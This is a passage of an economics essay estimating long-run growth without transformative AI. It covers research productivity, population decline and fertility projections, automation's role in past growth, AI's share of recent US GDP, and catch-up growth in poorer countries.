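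If one of these explanations is right, the outlook is better than Jones's accounting implies. Markets can't get worse forever, so the drag on growth would eventually end. Reforms that undid the damage would raise growth for a while, though the gain would be a level effect, like the gains from better use of talent.

The timing is a problem for this view. Of the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues estimate since the 1930s, a factor of about 24 had already occurred by the 1980s, and only a factor of 1.7 came between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the decline thus happened before the period that Fort and colleagues study, so whatever went wrong in markets since then can explain only a small part of it. (The early research data are the least reliable, so the true split may be less lopsided.)

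Their method also can't fully separate bad markets from weaker ideas. It compares firms with each other and assigns any change that affects all firms to "other factors." But much of an idea's value goes to firms that didn't invent it. If new ideas now benefit those firms less, the method would attribute the loss to other factors. Fort and colleagues mention this possibility.

### The researchers the world has not yet trained

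Fewer than 10 million people worldwide work full-time in research, or between one and two in every thousand. The United States, Western Europe and Japan, which have supplied most of the researchers so far, together have about a billion inhabitants. China and India each have more. Fernald and Jones note that China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25 percent more than the United States.

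Jones thinks the number of researchers could grow three- to sevenfold as the rest of the world develops. With λ/β at one third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women are another large source of talent, since they made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a century.

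Together with the 0.3 points from population growth, these gains come to between 0.8 and 1.0 percent a year. That is about three times the long-run rate in Jones's accounting, but at most half the historical trend. New researchers can replace the growth that used to come from a rising share of researchers in rich countries, but not also the growth that came from longer schooling and rising employment.

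The pool is large enough to last for decades. If the number of researchers worldwide grows 3 percent a year, a threefold increase takes 37 years and a sevenfold increase takes 65. During that time, ideas would keep adding about 1 percentage point to annual growth. If the other temporary sources end today, this lowers the cutoff from 8.5 percent to 7.7 or 7.5 percent.

China has so far offset most of a slowdown in the growth of research employment elsewhere. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, research employment grew 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but only 2.8 percent from 2003 to 2018. When Jones adds China and Russia, growth slows only from 3.2 percent between 1991 and 2003 to 3.0 percent afterwards. He warns that some Chinese research has helped China catch up with existing technology without advancing the frontier, though nobody knows how much. If a large part of it was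 catch-up, growth in frontier research has already slowed more than the combined figures suggest, but many Chinese researchers could still move into frontier work, even though China's population has started to shrink.

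## What happens to growth if the population shrinks?

Semi-endogenous growth theory predicts that if the number of researchers shrinks forever, income per person will rise toward a ceiling. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones estimates that this ceiling is less than twice today's income. But most projections don't show the world's population falling until the second half of this century, and at ordinary discount rates that delay removes much of the ceiling's effect on the extinction-risk cutoff.

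### How the ceiling arises

Jones's model has no separate profession of researchers. Everybody works and has ideas along the way, so research effort shrinks at the same rate as the population, which he calls η. The idea production function from the previous section then becomes

growth of A at time t = g × e^(−ληt) × (A/A₀)^(−β)

where g is today's growth rate and A₀ is today's level of technology. Growth falls for two reasons. Fewer people are looking for ideas, and each further idea takes more work. Adding up this growth over time gives

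(A/A₀)^β = 1 + βg × [1 − e^(−ληt)]/(λη)

With λ = 1, the fraction at the end is simply the amount of research people have done since today, counted in years of today's effort. If the population shrinks 1 percent a year, all the research that anybody will ever do adds up to only 100 years' worth. With β = 3 and g = 2 percent, the right-hand side therefore approaches 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 7, and technology approaches the cube root of 7, or 1.91 times today's level. In general,

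ceiling = A₀ × [1 + βg/(λη)]^(1/β)

Income per person rises in step with technology in this model, so the same multiple applies to income.

With a constant population, cumulative research effort keeps growing. After a century, it reaches 100 years' worth, and income is 1.91 times today's level. Income doubles after 117 years, triples after 433 and quadruples after 1,050. Income has no ceiling, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

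For a long time, growth is similar whether the population is constant or shrinking. After 50 years, it has fallen from 2 percent to 0.5 percent with a constant population and 0.36 percent with a shrinking one. In both cases, most of the fall happens because the number of researchers has stopped rising.

Jones starts from growth of 1 percent rather than 2. That is closer to what new ideas contribute to American growth, leaving out rising schooling and employment. He also tries two pairs of values for β and λ, because the evidence of Bloom and colleagues fits either pair. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's income. A few rows cover all the relevant cases because the ceiling depends on g and η only through their ratio.

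| Starting growth and population decline, per year | β = 3, λ = 1 | β = 2, λ = 0.75 | β = 0, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% (Jones) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2% and 1%, or 1% and 0.5% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2% and 0.5% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 55 |

The 1.9 at the top of Jones's range matches the 1.9 in the calculation above only by coincidence. The last column shows Romer's model, and even there growth ends if the population shrinks.

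If the population shrinks 1 percent a year, Jones's formula implies that technology takes 49 to 73 years to get halfway to its ceiling. His paper gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures fit a decline of 0.5 percent a year.

The model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if knowledge were lost at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population would eventually fall instead of levelling off.

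### An expanding cosmos or an empty planet

In the model in the second half of the paper, people choose how many children to have. Jones finds two possible long-run outcomes. In the "Expanding Cosmos," population and income per person both grow forever. In the "Empty Planet," income per person levels off while the population shrinks toward zero.

Parents in the model have too few children from society's point of view, because they ignore the value of their children's ideas to everyone else. Jones sets the model's parameters so that families, left alone, spend an eighth of their time raising children and the population shrinks 0.5 percent a year. A planner who counted that value would have them spend 46 percent of their time raising children, and the population would grow 1.16 percent a year.

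Even if the population keeps growing, income per person grows only 0.43 percent a year in the long run, so neither outcome supports a baseline of 2 percent growth forever. The population growth is also hard to take literally, since it would make the population 32 times larger after 300 years.

If the planner takes over too late, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. An extra person is valuable partly for the ideas they will add, and this part of their value shrinks as technological growth slows. After a long population decline, a few people share a huge stock of knowledge, and one more person adds almost nothing to it. Once technology grows less than about 0.1 percent a year, the planner no longer wants enough children to restart growth.

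With Jones's parameter values, if technology grows 2 percent a year today and the population starts shrinking now, growth falls below 0.1 percent a year after about 260 years. If technology grows 1 percent today, this takes about 240 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the years after that have about half a percent of the total weight, so the trap matters only to someone who gives distant generations nearly full weight.

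The result also depends on how the planner values people. Jones's planner maximizes the welfare of a family line, but Jones acknowledges that economists have no agreed standard for how many people there should be. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, as in one variant, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and the planner prefers the Empty Planet from the start, unless ideas are more important than Jones normally assumes.

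### Which population matters

A country's economy can keep growing after its own population peaks, because it can use ideas from other countries. Japan's population has been shrinking for more than a decade, but a Japanese firm can still adopt a process invented in Korea or California. According to Jones, long-run growth depends on the combined population of all the countries that create ideas, which may one day include the whole world.

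The population of the countries that now produce most ideas could peak well before the world's does. The United Nations counts 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, including China, Japan, Germany and Russia, and expects their combined population to fall 14 percent by 2054. It expects the combined population of 126 others to grow 38 percent over the same period. Many of the fastest-growing ones, such as Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have very few researchers.

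On the other hand, a larger share of people could become researchers as poorer countries develop. If researchers' share of the population tripled, it would offset 110 years of population decline at 1 percent a year, but this would only keep the number of researchers constant.

### When will the world's population peak?

A population without migration replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each. The United Nations puts the current world average at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, and expects it to reach 2.1 in the late 2040s. More than two thirds of humanity already live in countries below the replacement level, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*

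Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that global fertility is probably below the replacement rate for the first time. Part of the disagreement is about what the replacement rate is. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick put it at about 2.2 children per woman worldwide, because more children in poor countries die before they can have children of their own (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They also find that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected.

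The 2024 edition is still the latest from the UN Population Division. The table compares its projection with several others.

| Projection | Year of peak | Population at peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, central | Mid-2080s | 10.3 billion | 10.2 billion in 2100 |
| United Nations, lower fertility | Early 2060s | Just under 10 billion | About 9 billion in 2100 |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick | About 2056 | About 9 billion | Slow decline, then fast |
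| IIASA, central | About 2080 | About 10 billion | 4.2 billion in 2300 |
| IIASA, high fertility | After 2100 | Not stated | Over 15 billion in 2300 |

Buchholz's *Global population growth is slowing* (2026) describes the lower UN path. The last two rows come from *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), published by IIASA, an Austrian research institute, which presents projections by Samir KC, a demographer there. The two lowest of his scenarios end with about 1 billion people in 2300. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, says the population could peak as early as 2053, at 8.9 billion.

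The United Nations now puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade ago. That leaves a 20 percent chance that population will keep growing past 2100.

In IIASA's central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children on average, and the population shrinks about 0.4 percent a year between 2100 and 2300. At that rate, with 2 percent starting growth and β = 3, income levels off at about 2.5 times its starting level. For the population to shrink 1 percent a year, as in the earlier example, women worldwide would need to average roughly 1.5 children, which makes each generation almost 30 percent smaller than the one before. China is already on such a path. The UN expects it to lose 786 million people by 2100, more than half its present population.

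### Would stagnation come soon enough to matter?

The 8.3 percent cutoff for the stagnation path assumes that research effort starts shrinking today. In the next table, growth stays at 2 percent until the date in the first column, and then research effort either shrinks 1 percent a year or stays constant. As before, γ = 2 and β = 3, and D is the effective discount rate.

| End of 2 percent growth | Shrinking, D = 2% | Constant, D = 2% | Shrinking, D = 1% | Constant, D = 1% |
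|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8.3% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| 2056 | 5.9% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 2084 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Never | 4.9% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

If the change comes in 2084, when the UN projects population will peak, it raises the cutoff by only 0.3 points at a discount rate of 2 percent. By then incomes have more than tripled, and the years after 2084 have less than a third of the total weight. In every row, the cutoff is nearly the same whether research effort shrinks or merely stops growing. At this discount rate, population decline itself therefore matters little for the baseline, and the date when research effort stops growing matters more.

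That date could well be earlier than 2084, even if the UN is right about the population. Total population keeps rising for decades after births have fallen, because large older generations are still alive, but the number of young adults starts falling sooner. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to peak in the late 2050s, about 25 years before the population does. Since new researchers come from those age groups, the 2056 row may be the better guide unless a growing share of young people go into research.

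All the later dates in the table also assume that growth stays at 2 percent until then. If rising schooling and employment stop contributing sooner, growth will slow before population affects it.

A planner who gives nearly full weight to future generations has more reason to care about the population decline. As the discount rate approaches zero, the cutoff also approaches zero if the population is constant, but it approaches 5.8 percent with the 2.5-fold ceiling implied by IIASA's rate of decline.

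### Could fertility recover?

No known economic force pulls fertility back to the replacement level. An average of about two children per woman keeps the population stable, but individual families have no particular reason to choose that number. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, rejects the idea that societies will settle there. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound, from women who have postponed having children rather than given up on it. They think East Asia will probably stay near one child per woman, and northern Europe, where men and women share housework more equally, might hold at around 1.5.

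Financial incentives haven't raised birth rates much so far. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives this financial year, Aris reports, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. The United Nations estimates the chance of fertility returning to 2.1 births per woman within 30 years at 0.1 percent or less in China and South Korea. Recovery also gets harder with time, because by the late 2030s half the women in countries past their population peak will be too old to have children naturally.

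The case for a recovery is stronger over several centuries. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes a projection to 2300 that ranged from 2 to 26 billion people and ruled out a lasting world average below 1.2 children per woman. At that level the population would fall 98 percent in two centuries, and the forecasters thought humanity would probably act before then. Natural selection could also lead to a recovery. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If such groups keep their high fertility and their children stay, they will eventually make up most of the population.

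*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) includes scenarios in which fertility first stays low and then returns to the replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman. That return would only partly help growth, because it would stop the population decline without reversing it. The economy would then be on the constant-population path, where growth still fades. Steady growth would need fertility above replacement.

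### More education or more machines

Better education could make up for a shrinking number of researchers for a while. Another IIASA article, *Human capital growth persists with upcoming population decline*, describes a measure of population that weights people by their skills. By this measure, the population can keep growing after the headcount has peaked. Suppose researchers' average schooling rose by five years and, as in the first section's example, each year made them 5 percent more productive. Their effective number would be 28 percent higher, enough to offset about 25 years of population decline at 1 percent a year.

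To offset the decline forever, skills would have to grow forever, and as the previous section noted, Jones finds no evidence that they can. If skills get even slightly harder to build as they accumulate, they level off.

In some models, growth continues as the population falls because each remaining worker has more machines and buildings to use. In one by Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida, this alone makes income per person rise forever. Jones points out that they assume machines never wear out. If machines do wear out, capital per worker keeps rising only when the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. The population might shrink 1 percent a year, whereas capital loses at least 3 to 5 percent. There is also a limit to how many machines a worker can use. In a later model by Sasaki in which machines are a poor substitute for workers, even unlimited capital per person adds nothing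 to long-run growth.

Jones notes that cities could delay stagnation if they keep growing while the total population falls and if city-dwellers have more ideas than other people. He also names three developments that could prove the prediction wrong. High-fertility groups could spread, as in the Israeli example above. Medicine could eventually cut the death rate to zero, which would let the population grow despite low fertility. AI could produce the ideas that missing researchers would have had. A no-AI baseline can't assume this last development if it requires transformative AI, but it could include the more limited research tools that already exist.

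### Lower birth rates and higher output per worker

The strongest evidence against worrying about population decline comes from the past 70 years. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor, Beirne and Scott, 2026) compared countries, and regions within the United States, whose birth rates had fallen by different amounts. According to a summary from MIT, a country with one fewer birth per 100 inhabitants each year had about 22 percent higher output per working-age adult after 40 years, and 29 percent higher after 60. This gain offset the smaller number of workers, so total output was no lower.

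Their explanation is that firms develop and adopt labor-saving technology when young workers are scarce. Countries with lower birth rates moved toward high-tech exports and had faster TFP growth. In American regions with lower birth rates, a larger share of patents was for labor-saving technologies. More schooling and more women in paid work did not account for the results. The four economists concede, in a passage quoted in O'Sullivan's *Two prominent economists talk up population decline*, that they have "only indirect evidence" for the role of technology.

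Deaths in the Second World War gave them a way to separate an older population from a smaller one. Military deaths, mostly of young men, left a country with an older workforce, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. Countries that lost more soldiers later had higher GDP per person. Those that lost more civilians had lower GDP per person. This suggests that the benefit comes from a shortage of young workers and not from a small population. (Heavy civilian losses often came with ruined cities, which could also explain the second result.)

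If so, the benefit should be temporary. A population ages while its birth rate is falling, but if fertility then settles at a low level, the mix of ages settles too, even as the population keeps shrinking. The birth rate also has less room left to fall, since the world had 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 and 1.71 in 2025. On the study's 40-year estimate, a further fall to 1.0 would raise output per working-age adult by about 15 percent, adding about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth while it lasted. But the no-AI baseline concerns income per person, and the gain would disappear if the share of working-age adults in the population fell from 60 to 52 percent.

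The comparison also can't show what happens to the world's supply of ideas. Suppose ideas from around the world raise productivity 2 percent a year everywhere, and countries with few births gain an extra 0.5 percent by installing more robots. Now suppose births fall everywhere, and with fewer researchers worldwide, the shared gain drops from 2 percent to 1. Countries with the fewest births would still be 0.5 points ahead of the rest, so a study comparing countries would find the same benefit as before and miss the loss they all share. The problem is worse when comparing American regions, since a factory in Ohio can buy a robot designed in Massachusetts or Japan.

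The findings still matter for the baseline because they are good evidence that aging need not slow a country's growth over the next few decades, the decades that count most at a 2 percent discount rate. They would also matter for the longer run if scarce labor led firms to do more research in total, and not just to direct it toward saving labor, but a larger share of labor-saving patents is consistent with either.

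A direct test would require the world's population to shrink, which last happened for a sustained period after the plague of the 1300s. The closest substitutes are societies that lost contact with everyone else. Jones cites work by the economist Michael Kremer on Tasmania, where people gradually lost technologies over thousands of years of isolation, and on nearby Flinders Island, where the population died out. Kremer himself doubted that such losses matter much for the world. These were also tiny societies without writing, so they show that isolation can be dangerous for a small group but are weak evidence about several billion people with libraries and computers.

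## Does the historical trend already depend on technologies like AI?

In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones suggested that American growth might have slowed without inventions such as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. AI could then be the latest invention to keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer, a view he calls pessimistic but possible. If this view is right, a no-AI baseline of 2 percent growth already includes some of AI's benefits.

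A chart by Wynne and Derr leaves unclear whether the historical trend includes AI. They extend the 1.9 percent trend in US income per person to 2050 and describe the result as a future in which AI is "just the latest technology to come along," which implies that the trend includes AI. However, another line adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade because of AI, which implies that the trend excludes it. Other lines show a technological singularity and human extinction, but no line is explicitly a future without AI.

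### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate what would have happened to American productivity if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their model, output Y depends on a fixed set of tasks, each of which machines or people can do:

Y = Z × [∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and Z covers all other sources of productivity. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes every task essential, just as a restaurant with unlimited ingredients still needs a cook. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" because these tasks limit total output however productive the rest of the economy becomes.

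A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself saves nothing, since the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. TFP growth is therefore

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with changes in Z. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 percent a year, where −0.1 is people's improvement and 3.6 is how many percentage points a year faster machines improved than people. Machines' faster improvement therefore accounts for nearly all TFP growth.

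To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks that existed throughout the period and that people could in principle do, and to estimate at roughly ten-year intervals how far firms had automated each one. By its estimates, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with firms automating about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did each year.

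If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared by 2023. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did. But as those tasks became cheaper, their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have added little to growth. The 87 percent figure is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, firms automate the tasks with higher labor costs first.

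The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the minimum loss is 57 percent. If firms automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimates, machines' advantage over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, but their formula implies a minimum of less than 5 percent. They plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to measure its uncertainty, and they warn that their numbers may change. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a February summary of an earlier version of the paper, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

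### Why the 87 percent is not a forecast for a world without AI

The calculation behind the 87 percent reduction stops every form of automation, including tractors and spreadsheets. A country that gave up advanced AI could keep automating with ordinary software and simpler robots, so cutting the 2 percent trend by 87 percent would not give a good estimate of growth without AI.

The loss also takes time to build up. Jones and Tonetti model how individual industries would have grown through 2017 if automation had stopped in 1987. TFP growth would have been lower by at least 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers.

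They also assume that machines and people would have improved at their historical rates even if automation had stopped. They acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted. Companies might have invested less in improving machines if they couldn't use them for new tasks, which would make the loss larger. Or researchers might have focused on helping people do the remaining tasks, which would make it smaller.

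The paper doesn't simulate a halt to automation today. In its closest case, firms can never automate the last 3 percent of tasks, but automation still continues for decades. Growth in that case is indistinguishable from growth in the other cases for about 75 years and eventually falls to roughly 0.5 percent.

Their formula does, however, show how little growth a complete halt would leave. Capital now receives 42 percent of income in private business. If firms never automated another task, even infinitely productive machines on the tasks already automated would multiply output by only

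[1/(1 − 0.42)]^(0.3/0.7) = 1.26

Income rises 16 percent in ten years and levels off at 26 percent above today's if machines keep their 3.6-point advantage, capital grows in step with output, and people don't improve at their tasks. In Jones's adoption model with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, this path gives an extinction-risk cutoff of 9.6 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for steady growth. If people instead get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their forecasts, the cutoff is 7.3 percent. A future without transformative AI should be better than either of these scenarios, because other automation would continue.

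### Growth if AI continues the historical pattern

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a model in which automation and research reinforce each other. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth. Growth speeds up slowly because the economy still depends on tasks that people do.

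In the other main scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

These two scenarios offer one way to defend Jones's 2 percent baseline. If society gives up only the AI that would break with the past, and ordinary AI keeps spreading, growth of 2 to 2.5 percent is a reasonable estimate. If growth rises steadily from 2 to 2.5 percent over 50 years and keeps rising at that pace, the cutoff is 4.5 percent. But if giving up transformative AI means stopping all progress in AI, 2 percent may be too high, and we can't tell from the model by how much.

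Critics mostly think the forecasts underestimate AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of AI's effect. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because robots would soon do the tasks that now hold the economy back. Such growth would raise the value of adopting AI but wouldn't change how fast incomes grow without AI.

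Another criticism does affect the baseline. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that ideas in the model improve all tasks through a single stock of knowledge, so firms can't aim research at bottlenecks. If real firms can, an economy that stopped automating would also find ways around some of its bottlenecks, and the calculation above is too pessimistic.

### AI's share of recent US growth

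AI now affects the growth figures that forecasters start from. Companies are building data centers, and many households are spending more because rising technology shares have made them richer. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent between July and September.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports that conclusion from Goldman Sachs, along with Jason Furman's calculation that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. Much of the difference comes from imports. If a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but GDP subtracts the same amount as imports, so the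 purchase itself adds nothing to American output.

The most useful estimates for 2026 come from four analyses. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve analysis *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their first-quarter result. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, makes similar calculations for the bank ING. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, uses the revised third-quarter data. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom.

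| Estimate | Period | What it includes | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightley, broadest | Year to second quarter | All information processing equipment, software and data centers; imports not subtracted | 50% of growth |
| Knightley, preferred | Year to second quarter | Computers, software and data centers, minus net imports | 36% of growth |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter | Software, data centers, power and computers, adjusted for trade | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
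| Econbrowser | Third quarter | Computers and software, minus imports of computers and chips | About zero |
| Furman, investment only | Boom so far | Effects through the whole economy, without productivity gains | GDP 0.3% higher |
| Furman, with stock market | Boom so far | The same, plus spending from stock gains | GDP 0.6% higher |

The best accounting estimate of the AI boom's share of growth is about a third for the year to mid-2026, though the share varies widely from quarter to quarter. Furman's results are more relevant to a baseline because they address how much lower GDP would be without the boom. In his simulation, extra demand from AI leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which reduces housing construction and other investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, adds that data centers compete with other projects for construction workers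 and have helped drive up computer prices. Without AI, some of those workers and machines would be used to produce other things.

The stock market effect is uncertain too. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that rising share prices caused about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. They assume people spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. Knightley assumes 1.5 cents, because rich households own most of the shares and spend less of their gains. This gives an effect of 0.44 percent of GDP.

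None of this changes the long-run trend much. If AI had added 0.7 percentage points to growth in both 2023 and 2024, it would have raised the average since 1870 by about 0.01 points. Furman's larger estimate is an effect on the level of income rather than its growth rate. Permanently losing 0.6 percent of income would raise the extinction-risk cutoff by less than 0.1 points. A lasting contribution to growth from productivity would matter more, but Furman sees only small and debatable signs of one so far. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, but this pattern has been fairly consistent over time, so AI may not be the cause.

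### What GDP statistics miss

Official figures also leave out some of AI's contribution to growth. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that these figures have recently understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, because they miss most of the value Nvidia adds by designing chips.

In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it abroad to a server maker for $40,000. An American data center then buys the finished server for $50,000. GDP counts the $50,000 as investment and subtracts the same amount as an import. It should also count Nvidia's $30,000 contribution as an export, but Nvidia sells the chip while it is still abroad, so customs records don't show one. Epoch AI warns that this omission could lower measured GDP growth by almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits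 keep growing exponentially.

This gap doesn't bias a no-AI baseline if the analyst uses the same statistics throughout. Suppose measured growth is 2.1 percent, of which AI contributes 0.7 percentage points. Correcting for Nvidia raises the two numbers to 2.4 and 1.0, but subtracting AI's contribution leaves 1.4 percent either way. An analyst who subtracts the corrected contribution from uncorrected growth gets 1.1 percent, which is too low.

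A different problem is how to count improvements in AI itself. Korinek and McKelvey, cited in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), estimate that the AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and grew roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. The sector is about 0.8 percent of US GDP, so at face value this growth would add some 20 percentage points to GDP growth. But the quality adjustment mainly measures increases in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and GDP doesn't rise in proportion to either. Jones and Tonetti note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously.

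### Removing AI from a trend or forecast

The basic calculation is simple:

growth without AI = forecast growth − AI's contribution to that forecast

If AI contributes a percentage points a year for T years, income without AI ends up at e^(−aT) times the forecast level, and growth then returns to its earlier rate. In the table, the forecast is for growth of 2 percent a year, including AI's contribution. The cutoffs are for γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent. The first two contributions are Goldman Sachs's low and median estimates, which Wynne and Derr cite.

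| AI's contribution to the forecast | Growth without AI | Income after 25 years, compared with forecast | Extinction-risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points for ten years | 1.7%, then 2% | 3% lower | 5.1% |
| 1.5 points for ten years | 0.5%, then 2% | 14% lower | 5.8% |
| 0.3 points forever | 1.7% | 7% lower | 5.5% |
| A third of growth forever | 1.33% | 15% lower | 6.3% |
| None | 2% | Same | 4.9% |

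How long the contribution lasts matters as much as its size. A 0.3-point contribution that never ends raises the cutoff three times as much as one that lasts a decade. The row that removes a third of growth forever shows the effect of mistaking a temporary investment boom for a permanent source of growth.

To estimate growth without AI, an analyst should subtract only the AI contribution that a forecast already includes. The Goldman Sachs estimates of AI's effect run up to 3 percentage points a year, but they are additions to other growth, and a historical trend has no such addition to remove. Subtracting 3 points from a 2 percent trend would mean that incomes shrink 1 percent a year without AI. The calculation is easiest for forecasts that state their AI adjustment, as the Congressional Budget Office's does.

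The right baseline also depends on which AI society would give up. If people keep using today's systems and refuse only transformative AI, the no-AI baseline should include the gains from today's systems. Subtracting them would overstate how much growth society would lose by being cautious.

Separating AI's effect from that of everything else will get harder. Soto and colleagues describe one method, which extends the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and attributes any investment above it to AI. They warn that this becomes less reliable as other trends change, because nobody observes how much companies would have invested without AI. The same uncertainty applies to research, because many scientists and engineers who now work on AI would otherwise work on other technologies. Simply subtracting AI's contribution leaves out what they would have invented.

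## How much does catch-up growth in poorer countries add?

World income per person can grow faster than income at the frontier for decades, even without new inventions, because most people live in countries that don't yet use the best existing methods. A hospital that starts using a 30-year-old vaccine, for example, makes its patients better off without adding to the world's stock of ideas. For models of AI risk, this growth matters out of proportion to its share of world GDP, because it goes to people who gain the most from extra consumption. How much of it a baseline should include is uncertain, because poorer countries did not generally catch up before the 1990s and have done so slowly since. Outside China and India, they have made no collective progress in catching up since about 2019.

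### A country at one fifth of frontier income

Economists usually measure the gap between two countries as the logarithm of the ratio of their incomes. If a country closes a constant share of that gap each year, its growth is

growth = frontier growth + share closed × ln(frontier income / own income)

A country at one fifth of frontier income has a log income gap of ln 5, or 1.61. If it closes 1 percent of that gap each year, it initially grows about 1.6 percentage points faster than the frontier. This advantage shrinks as the gap narrows. The table assumes frontier growth of 2 percent a year.

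| Years from now | Income as a share of frontier income | Catch-up bonus | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.6 points | 3.6% |
| 25 | 29% | 1.3 points | 3.3% |
| 50 | 38% | 1.0 points | 3.0% |
| 100 | 55% | 0.6 points | 2.6% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.2 points | 2.2% |

After a century, the country is about 20 times as rich as today, while the frontier is 7.4 times as rich. Catch-up can contribute at most a factor of five, so it raises the level of income but not the long-run growth rate, and the full effect takes centuries.

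### World growth depends on the weights

Suppose the world has 1 billion people with incomes of $60,000 and 7 billion with incomes of $12,000. Incomes grow 2 percent a year in the rich group and 3.6 percent in the poor group. The average growth rate then depends on how much weight each group gets. In the first row of the table, prices in the poor group are assumed to be half those in the rich group, so the poor group's output counts for half as much at market exchange rates.

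| Weighting | Weight of the poor group | World growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 41% | 2.7% |
| GDP adjusted for prices | 58% | 2.9% |
| Number of people | 88% | 3.4% |

The choice of weights matters about as much in real data. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) estimates that total world GDP grew 2.9 percent in 2025 with market exchange rates and 3.5 percent with price-adjusted weights, using the same national figures for both.

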